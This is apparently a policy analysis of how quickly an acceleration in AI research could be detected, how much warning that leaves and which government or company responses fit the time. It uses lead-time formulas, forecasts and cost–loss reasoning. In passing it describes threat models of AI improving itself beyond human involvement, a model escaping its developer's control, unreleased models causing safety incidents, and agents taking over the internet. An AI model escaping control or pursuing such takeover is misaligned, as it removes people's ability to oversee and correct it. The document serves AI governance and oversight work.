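Headcount is an ambiguous sign of what caused an acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in Anthropic's speed-up. By the same formula with equal weights, hiring alone could double the overall pace only if staff numbers were about six times what the old trend implied, and that ignores the difficulty of coordinating so many people. Hiring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, though Anthropic's payroll records could show how much it contributed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a company may need fewer researchers if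 AI does their work, or want more of them as long as people remain the bottleneck.

Algorithmic efficiency is the most direct measure, because it should rise if research is going faster. Companies can calculate how much less compute they need each year to reach a fixed score. But Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress.

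Efficiency also depends on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that trains a much bigger model can therefore measure a rise in efficiency without discovering anything new, and wrongly credit research for a gain that came from using more compute.

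### Which indicators move first

Chan and colleagues propose 14 standard metrics for AI R&D automation. Some come from experiments, such as AI scores on research tasks and comparisons of people working with and without AI. Others come from surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, or company accounts. One metric is the share of research spending that goes to compute instead of staff, which should rise as AI replaces labour. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric is reliable but that several can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

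Some call scores on research tasks a leading indicator of automation, because AI has to be able to do the work before companies can hand it over. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes such scores, along with compute efficiency and staff views, as lagging proxies for how much AI has already automated. A measure such as staff views can be both, since it may trail the automation but still precede the next model's benchmark scores, which is what matters for an early warning.

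| Indicator | Timing relative to benchmark scores | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and compute budgets | Before | Companies may use the chips to serve customers |
| AI scores on research tasks | Before, if the tasks are realistic | AI may be able to do work that companies don't yet give it |
| Researchers' use of time, staff surveys, merged code | Before the next models' scores | More activity may not mean more progress |
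| Algorithmic efficiency | Slightly before, inside the company | Larger training runs can raise it |
| Headcount | Either | Automation can raise or lower it |
| Revenue and published discoveries | Mostly after | Prices, marketing and publication delays affect them |

Revenue is a partial exception, because it also pays for later compute. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But much of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since it was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

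Leading indicators give more advance notice the longer a company takes to turn better research into a finished model. The amount of code merged at Anthropic was already rising in 2025, so someone watching it could have seen a change before the spring of 2026, when the company's capability scores first suggested one. Outsiders could not have seen it then, because Anthropic did not publish the data until June 2026. If an indicator moves three months early but a government receives the data four months late, the government gets no early warning.

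Anthropic and OpenAI both now report figures on productivity and on the role of AI in their research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither has proposed a level of these metrics that would trigger limits. Setting a level is difficult while analysts disagree about whether researchers would have to work five times or 40 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

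## How much time a warning leaves

The time to respond to a warning ends at the danger point, the level of AI capability by which a response must already be in place. An acceleration brings the danger point closer, and the monitor needs part of the remaining time to obtain the scores, notice the change and confirm it. The lead time is whatever is left:

$$L=T-o-d-c$$

- $T$ is the time from the start of the acceleration to the danger point.
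- $o$ is the observation lag.
- $d$ is the detection delay.
- $c$ is the time analysts need to confirm the alarm.

$T$ depends on how far away the danger point is and how fast progress becomes. If the distance is $P$ years of progress at the old pace, and $k(t)$ is the new pace as a multiple of the old one, then

$$\int_0^T k(t)\,dt=P.$$

### A worked example

Suppose the danger point is three years of old-pace progress away when the acceleration begins. At 14 ECI points a year that is 42 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If the pace doubles and stays there, the frontier covers the distance in 18 months. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every six months, it reaches $2\times4^t$ times the old pace after $t$ years. Solving

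$$\frac{2(4^T-1)}{\ln 4}=3$$

gives $T=0.81$ years, or just under ten months.

The example assumes a three-month observation lag and the five-month detection delay calculated earlier for a doubled pace. It allows two and a half months for confirmation because, by Lorica's account, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic.

| Months | Pace stays at double | Pace doubles again every six months |
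|---|---|---|
| From onset to danger point | 18 | 9.7 |
| Observation lag | −3 | −3 |
| Detection delay | −5 | −5 |
| Left at the alarm | 10 | 1.7 |
| Confirmation | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Lead time | 7.5 | −0.8 |

In the compounding case, analysts would confirm the acceleration more than three weeks after the danger point. The alarm comes after eight months in both cases, but by then the frontier has covered 73% of the distance to the danger point with compounding, compared with 44% with a steady doubling.

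A compounding acceleration moves away from the old trend faster, so a detector should pick it up slightly sooner. Detection would take about four months under the assumptions behind the five-month figure. Confirmation would then come at about the danger point, which is still too late to act.

Gradual acceleration doesn't necessarily leave more time than a sudden jump. If the pace of progress doubles gradually over two years, the frontier takes 24 months to reach the danger point, six more than after a sudden doubling. But a detector would take about 14 months to pick up the gradual change, so the lead time is only four and a half months.

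### What each saving is worth

Shortening any of the three delays by a month adds a month of lead time, so the most valuable improvement is the one that can realistically save the most time.

| Change to the example | Lead time, pace stays at double | Lead time, pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| No observation lag | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| Detection in 3 months instead of 5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
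| Confirmation in 1 month instead of 2.5 | 9 | 0.7 |
| All three improvements | 14 | 5.7 |
| Danger point 4 years away instead of 3 | 13.5 | 1.0 |

Eliminating the observation lag helps most, and a company can do this by sharing scores on the day it measures them. The detection delay can't be eliminated, because a detector has to wait for several new models. Even cutting it to three months would require roughly halving the scatter around the trend. Confirmation could take less time if the investigators had access to the company before the alarm.

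A more distant danger point adds much less lead time when progress compounds. If the danger point is further away by a year of progress at the old pace, that adds six months of lead time when the pace doubles and then holds steady, but less than two months when progress compounds, because by then the frontier is advancing about six times as fast as it used to.

Preventing the pace from compounding would add 8.3 months to the lead time, compared with 6.5 months for all three monitoring improvements together. But someone would have to decide to slow development early on, when the evidence is weakest.

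### How long companies use models before outsiders can test them

The three-month observation lag in the example is within the range of documented cases. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, about seven months before releasing the model. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before the release.

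The lag for Claude Mythos Preview was shorter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026, and the company published the model's scores six weeks later, on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, was not available to the general public until June, so anyone relying on released models would have faced a lag of more than three months.

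These cases don't show a trend, because one interval starts at the end of pretraining and the other at the start of internal use. For many models, no start date is available. A revised version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that staff apparently used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could, but doesn't say for how long.

There are reasons to expect longer lags. Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a public release takes a lot of work that internal research doesn't need. Engineers have to build safeguards and interfaces, lawyers have to review the product, and the model needs extra training for everyday uses such as designing slides. In a race to build better AI, this work slows the company down. Releases might also provoke a political reaction if each new model replaced more workers.

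Safety fears give some employees another reason to hold models back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic had already disclosed in its August Risk Report an internal "Model 2" that outperformed Claude Mythos 5, the company's top public model at the time according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026).

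Researchers disagree about whether companies will release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 interview participants who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. One expected companies to sell smaller models trained from a large one that they never release. Public scores would then keep rising but would be a poor measure of the best model's capabilities.

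Even if the lag stays constant, it hides more progress as the pace increases. In three months, the frontier gains 3.5 ECI points at the old pace and 7 at double that pace. In the compounding example, it gains about 15 in the three months before the alarm. Companies can also get more out of the same model by running it with more computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a rough guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that companies use about 10,000 times as much as outsiders do.

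A company can end the observation lag before release by publishing scores for a model that nobody outside can use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report benchmark scores at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. That would limit the lag to three months and usually make it much shorter. With a yearly report, the average wait would be six months, longer than the whole detection delay. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

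### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led some forecasters to expect much faster progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published new estimates of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, Daniel Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and he gave a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029.

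They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give a range of dates for when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Forecast | Months after METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | 3 |
| Extending the trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July to September 2027 | 8–10 |
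| Extending the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July to December 2027 | 8–13 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 | 11–13 |
| Extending staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 | About 20 |

If the superhuman researcher is the danger point, METR's report gave between three and 20 months of warning. The agreement between the methods is weaker than it seems, because most of them depend on data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their productivity, or METR misjudged how much of the speed-up AI caused, several forecast dates would all shift later. Other simplifications could make the forecasts too late. For example, the simple extrapolations mostly leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring.

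The February date is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the simulation gave this less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the runs that match it means relying on a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues are investigating what went wrong and have not reached strong conclusions. When they also require the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moves later.

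Other forecasters also think there may be very little time. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

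### Whether the feedback loop would keep accelerating

These forecasts differ partly because people disagree about what happens once AI does most of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It criticises the assumption that fully automating AI research would be enough to produce such an acceleration. In its basic model, human labour and AI produce better algorithms, which combine with training compute to produce better AI.

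A simplified version of this loop shows why full automation might not be enough. Suppose that efficiency doubles in the first six months and every further doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the last. Each doubling lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. If experiments still need as much compute as before and matter as much as labour, each doubling speeds up research by a factor of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If better algorithms also halve the compute that experiments need, the factor is 2.

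| Months needed for each doubling of efficiency | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments stay as expensive | 6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Experiments become cheaper | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The same degree of automation leads to a slowdown in one case and an explosion in the other. Someone monitoring the trend would at first see the same six-month doubling in both cases, so an early alarm cannot show which one has begun.

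*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These figures count only gains from software, measured against the recent pace of total AI progress. Growth in computing power would add further progress.

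If the danger point were three years away at the old pace when such an explosion began, the more moderate outcome would put it less than 12 months away. With the delays from the worked example, less than six weeks would remain after confirmation. If ten years of progress happened evenly over one year, the frontier would reach the danger point in 3.6 months, and a three-month observation lag would use up nearly all of that time.

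However, those probabilities apply to an explosion that begins when AI has fully automated AI research. Partial automation can speed up progress before then, as METR thinks it did at Anthropic, so a monitor may be able to raise an alarm earlier.

### The case for slower progress

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower progress than Kokotajlo. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil said they disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. For progress to explode, better AI would have to use those resources far more efficiently, and the loop of self-improvement would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil considers the evidence for this insufficient and puts the chance of it happening in the next three years at 10–20%,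 while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. If that is right, METR's report came more than 13 years ahead, and a delay of a few months in detection would hardly matter. But Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. That chance is too high to plan only for the slow case, and Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on the need for a realistic plan either way.

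Deciding what counts as progress may be another bottleneck. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the critic Cindy Wu argues that AI can improve rapidly only on a well-defined measure, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat on. Patel replies that AI research has many hard measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it learns a new video game. Improvements to the underlying learning methods then help in many fields. The design behind today's language models, for instance, began as a way to improve translation.

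Patel also supported a study comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did, and that the data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI might be able to take it over.

The study used public datasets and covered only pretraining, so it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where companies need realistic tasks and reliable scoring. In METR's November tests, its researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, which supports Wu on this point. If designing good tasks and tests remains hard for AI, the pace of progress may rise and then level off while people do that work.

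### Where the danger point lies

People disagree about what the danger point is, and no one knows how far away it is. Lifland and colleagues consider the superhuman AI researcher the critical step, because they think companies are not on track to make one safe and China could probably steal the method for training it. Christiano worries about AI strong enough to overthrow a government. An official responsible for computer networks might choose the point at which AI can break into them unaided, which could come much earlier than the other two.

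Even a single definition may not give a clear date. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) list conditions for AI to be close to improving itself without people. AI would have to write better code every few months, progress from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and take over more of engineers' work without loss of quality. Researchers at AI companies would also have to consider its work better than that of the best human coders. All of these can happen gradually, and at different times in different companies.

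A warning can arrive in time only if the danger point is far enough away when the acceleration starts. In the worked example, analysts confirm the acceleration after 10.5 months. If the pace of progress doubles and then holds steady, the danger point must start more than 1.75 years of old-pace progress away to leave any lead time. If the acceleration compounds, it must start more than 3.4 years away. If it is closer, the frontier passes it before analysts confirm the acceleration, however accurate the detector is.

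Some dangers can also arrive before any change in the general trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in exploiting software flaws when the general index had hardly moved. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. These incidents happened during the observation lag, before outsiders could test the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

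However, an alarm threshold can be far from the danger point. METR, for example, considered the July models low-risk even though they might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is expected when a threshold is set well below the danger point, but it is hard to know how much progress separates the two.

### Lead times in four scenarios

The estimates in this table are original calculations using the lead-time formula, not figures from published forecasts. They cover several combinations of pace, distance and delay. A negative number means the warning comes too late.

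- **Unfavourable:** the danger point is two years of old-pace progress away and the delays total 13.5 months, because the detector needs eight months to rule out a jump.
- **Central:** the distance is three years and the delays total 10.5 months, as in the worked example.
- **Favourable:** the distance is four years and the delays total 5.5 months, because the monitor receives company scores immediately and detects the change in three months.

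| What the pace does | Unfavourable | Central | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles for a year, then returns to the old pace | −1.5 months | 13.5 months | 30.5 months |
| Doubles and stays there | −1.5 months | 7.5 months | 18.5 months |
| Starts at double, then doubles every 12 months | −4.5 months | 2 months | 9.5 months |
| Starts at double, then doubles every 6 months | −6 months | −1 month | 6 months |

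METR's measurements fit a steady doubling at Anthropic, and nobody has yet measured a pace of progress that itself doubles every six months. A pace that doubles more slowly is harder to rule out. In the figures that Lifland and colleagues use, the speed-up due to AI rises from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, a rate that doubles it every 12 months. This rate is based on two uncertain estimates, but if it continued, the central lead time would be two months instead of seven and a half.

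At Anthropic, the faster trend began in October 2025, and METR's public report followed 13 months later. If progress has continued at double the old pace since October 2025, a danger point that was then three years away at the old pace would arrive in April 2027, about five months after the report. One that was two years away would have arrived in October 2026, while METR's staff were still working at the company.

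## What can be done with the time, and what it is worth

A danger point in April 2027 would leave five months of warning. That is enough time for a company to delay a model or for a regulator to use a power it already has, but too little to pass almost any new law.

### How long responses take

In the central example, decision-makers have seven and a half months after confirmation if the pace doubles and stays there, and two months or less if it keeps rising. Past responses have taken from hours to years.

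| Response | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Leaders of four AI companies endorse slower progress, September 2026 | 9 hours |
| Order under existing law | Italy's data protection authority restricts ChatGPT after a data leak, March 2023 | 10 days |
| Voluntary accord | Six companies sign at the White House after the September statements | 17 days |
| State law | California's SB 53, from introduction in January 2025 to application in January 2026 | 12 months |
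| EU law | The AI Act, from proposal in April 2021 to the first duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 | 51 months |
| Treaty | The Partial Test Ban Treaty, from the opening of talks in October 1958 to entry into force in October 1963 | 59 months |

The statements and the accord came quickly because they bound nobody. On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and by evening Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

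A company can do more on its own authority. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At Anthropic's recent pace, its models gain about 3 ECI points in six weeks.

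Italy's regulator could act within ten days because it used a data protection law already in force. OpenAI made changes and restored the service four weeks later. Laws written for AI have taken much longer. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. California was faster, but SB 53 built on a bill the governor had vetoed the year before.

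The main proposal in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, one member of Congress was still pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill, Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The bill was still before Congress in late October.

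The final round of talks on the test ban took only 11 days, but negotiators had worked on the subject for almost five years, and they made agreement easier by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A treaty on AI would need comparable groundwork to move that fast, and there is none. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). However, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

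### What fits into one month, six months and two years

The next table roughly sorts possible measures by how soon they could take effect. It draws on the cases above and on the regulatory options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Time available | Feasible measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Delaying a release or limiting it to selected users; closer oversight of AI's work inside the company; a temporary pause in training | They buy time but solve little by themselves |
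| Six months | Better security for model weights; outside evaluators inside companies; minimum shares of computing power for safety work | They need skilled auditors and access to companies |
| Two years | A new law; a system of independent risk assessors; possibly a first international agreement | They come too late in most of the lead-time scenarios |

A pause is the simplest measure to enforce. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. Under a milder rule, companies would have to reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including developing better models. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so they would have little reason to use it for improvements they wanted to keep from rivals, and auditors would not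 have to decide what counts as safety research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust the shares using a capability index such as the ECI.

Another of their options targets the feedback loop directly by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. At Anthropic's recent pace, a nine-month-old model would be about 22 ECI points behind the newest one. Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. If a new model arrived every ten weeks, that wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 12 weeks.

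Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already impose a slowdown with hardly any preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. But *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says the world lacks the tools to control the speed of progress deliberately. The two views are compatible, because checking that one country's companies have stopped training is much easier than holding every company in the world to a chosen speed.

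Staged release, in which selected users get a model first, helps with some dangers more than others. With Mythos Preview, it gave defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers had the same abilities. But delaying a release does not slow an acceleration inside the company, and it lengthens the observation lag for anyone who depends on public models.

People also disagree about how much a few extra months would achieve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, and Amodei believes that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that making advanced AI safe could take decades. If so, a short delay would help mainly by giving governments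 time to arrange a longer one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also argues that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, though they may be the best in the industry.

### When a weak alarm justifies action

Weather forecasters have a simple rule, the cost–loss model, for deciding when a forecast justifies a precaution. Suppose that a frost would cost a farmer £10,000 and that covering the crops costs £1,000. If the covers prevent all the damage, they are worth using when the chance of frost is above 10%. If they prevent only half of it, the chance has to be above 20%. In general, acting is worthwhile when

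$$p\,r>\frac{C}{L},$$

where $p$ is the probability of harm, $r$ the share of the loss that acting prevents, $C$ the cost of acting and $L$ the loss.

In the earlier example, one alarm raised the probability of an acceleration to 21%. The probability of harm could be lower, because a real acceleration might be harmless. The simplest way to account for this is to define $L$ as the average loss from all real accelerations to which nobody responds, including the harmless ones. We can then use 21% as $p$. The table sets $L$ at 100 units. Its costs and benefits are invented, since nobody has good estimates of them.

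| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra security and oversight | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| A training delay of several weeks | 3 | 20% | 15% |
| Limits on using new models for AI research | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| A coordinated slowdown for a year | 30 | 60% | 50% |

After a single alarm, the probability is 21%, enough to justify the first two measures. A second, independent alarm would raise it to 38%, enough to justify the limits on research, and a third would raise it to about 60%, enough to justify the slowdown.

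The same numbers give the detector's value. Without a detector, the probability of an acceleration is 10%, which is too low to justify the training delay. A company that delayed training after every alarm would do so 432 times in 1,000 periods. These delays would cause 1,296 units of loss and prevent 1,800 in the 90 periods when the alarm was right, for a net gain of 504 units. A perfect detector would gain 1,700, so this poor one provides about 30% of the possible benefit. Ordering a year-long slowdown after every alarm would cause 12,960 units of loss and prevent only 5,400, which is much worse than having no detector.

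If a government could cancel the slowdown after two and a half months, once investigators had found the alarm to be false, the loss from a false alarm would be about 6 units instead of 30. Starting the slowdown at 21% would then be slightly better than never having one. This assumes that companies can resume where they stopped, which would not be true if foreign rivals had overtaken them in the meantime.

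Someone who expects a loss ten times as large can divide every minimum probability by ten. Even the year-long slowdown is then justified at a probability of only 5%. That is less than the 10% that applied before any alarm, so this person should want the slowdown without waiting for one. Someone who expects a tenth of the loss would need a probability of 50% to justify even the cheapest measure. Much of the argument about acting on a warning is therefore about how bad the outcome could be, which better benchmarks can't settle.

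### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a measured condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a specified action. It can shorten the response time because the argument about what to do takes place before the alarm instead of after it. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

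The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a trigger based on pace. It applies when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A doubling of the pace, like the one METR estimates at Anthropic, is far below this fivefold threshold. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would also bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. If the danger point had been three years away at the 2024 pace, it would then be only about four months away at the faster one.

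The framework also calls for stronger security at an earlier point, when a model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise recommends a level of security for models that have helped to speed up AI progress substantially. Neither threshold is easy to measure, so a company could argue for months about whether it had reached one. A numerical threshold is clearer, but people can still dispute whether a model has reached it when the estimate is close, as happened with Anthropic's twofold threshold.

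The sharpest dispute about government powers concerns a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Politico published it in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its conditions for blocking a model:

- The risk has to be foreseeable and imminent.
- It has to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
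- It has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court, and no other agency may suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Critics said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would, and objected that evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, which deals with overriding state laws.

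One argument for narrow powers is that a government able to stop any model on vague grounds could use this power against companies it dislikes. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that rules based on subjective risk assessments are vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials. But under the leaked draft, an alarm about the pace of progress would give the government no power, because an acceleration isn't an imminent cyberattack. By the time officials could prove that an attack was imminent, most of the lead time would be gone.

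One compromise would give officials more power as the evidence gets stronger. An alarm could let them inspect a company and require better security, while an order to stop training would still need confirmation and a court's approval. Amodei has since moved some way towards regulating pace. Amodei's second essay outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and Mowshowitz supports its position that states should remain free to pass stricter laws.

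### Objections to relying on a warning

Governments may do little with a warning if they have no plan ready. In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and three rivals endorsed the call to slow down. Members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act, Berkowitz reports, but the quickest measure available was a voluntary accord.

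This argument supports planning but is only a weak case against monitoring. Barnett and Scher propose building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if governments ever decide to. They argue that even people who doubt the dangers of misaligned AI should want this option, since it would also help against terrorism and international instability. Some of the preparation, such as drafting an emergency order and training auditors, is cheap enough to do before any warning.

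Repeated false alarms could be more damaging. In the 21% example, the detector raises nearly four false alarms for every real one, and officials who had acted on the first few might ignore the next. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to raise real ones. Publishing a probability with each alarm would also help, because a false alarm would not discredit a monitor that had given a 21% chance, provided that about one in five such alarms turned out to be real.

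A monitoring body that wants never to miss an acceleration might exaggerate the chance of one. Some weather forecasters do this with small chances of rain, reporting 5% as 20%, for example, because people complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Officials could check for exaggeration by testing the monitor's probabilities on simulated histories.

The news itself might also speed up the race. A company that learns that its rival's progress has doubled may cut corners to keep up, and a government may decide that it can't risk falling behind. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued in September that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. In China, the companies' proposal met with suspicion and was called a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

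Amodei accepts part of this argument. If democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The lead is hard to measure, but Z.ai's GLM-5.1 took eight months to reach GPT-5's level on the ECI, and unreleased American models may add several months. Lifland and colleagues point out that a slowdown in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. A unilateral slowdown could therefore safely last somewhat longer than the lead.

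So far, news of faster progress has not had a clearly bad effect. When Amodei announced in September that AI was advancing "drastically faster", the leaders of rival companies publicly agreed to slow down instead of promising to catch up. Such statements are easy to make, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released record-setting models in November. But the companies already compete intensely and learn a good deal about each other from products and from staff who change jobs, so keeping an acceleration secret would mostly hide it from the public and governments. Monitors can reduce the remaining risk that the news leads rivals to speed up by publishing the pace of progress without the methods behind it.

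### What monitoring adds to existing beliefs

A warning has little value if decision-makers already expect what it warns of. The record of the past 18 months suggests that most did not expect AI to progress as fast as it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what happened with forecasts from several groups, including superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events.

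| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
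| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in a 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were above average on both benchmarks but still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

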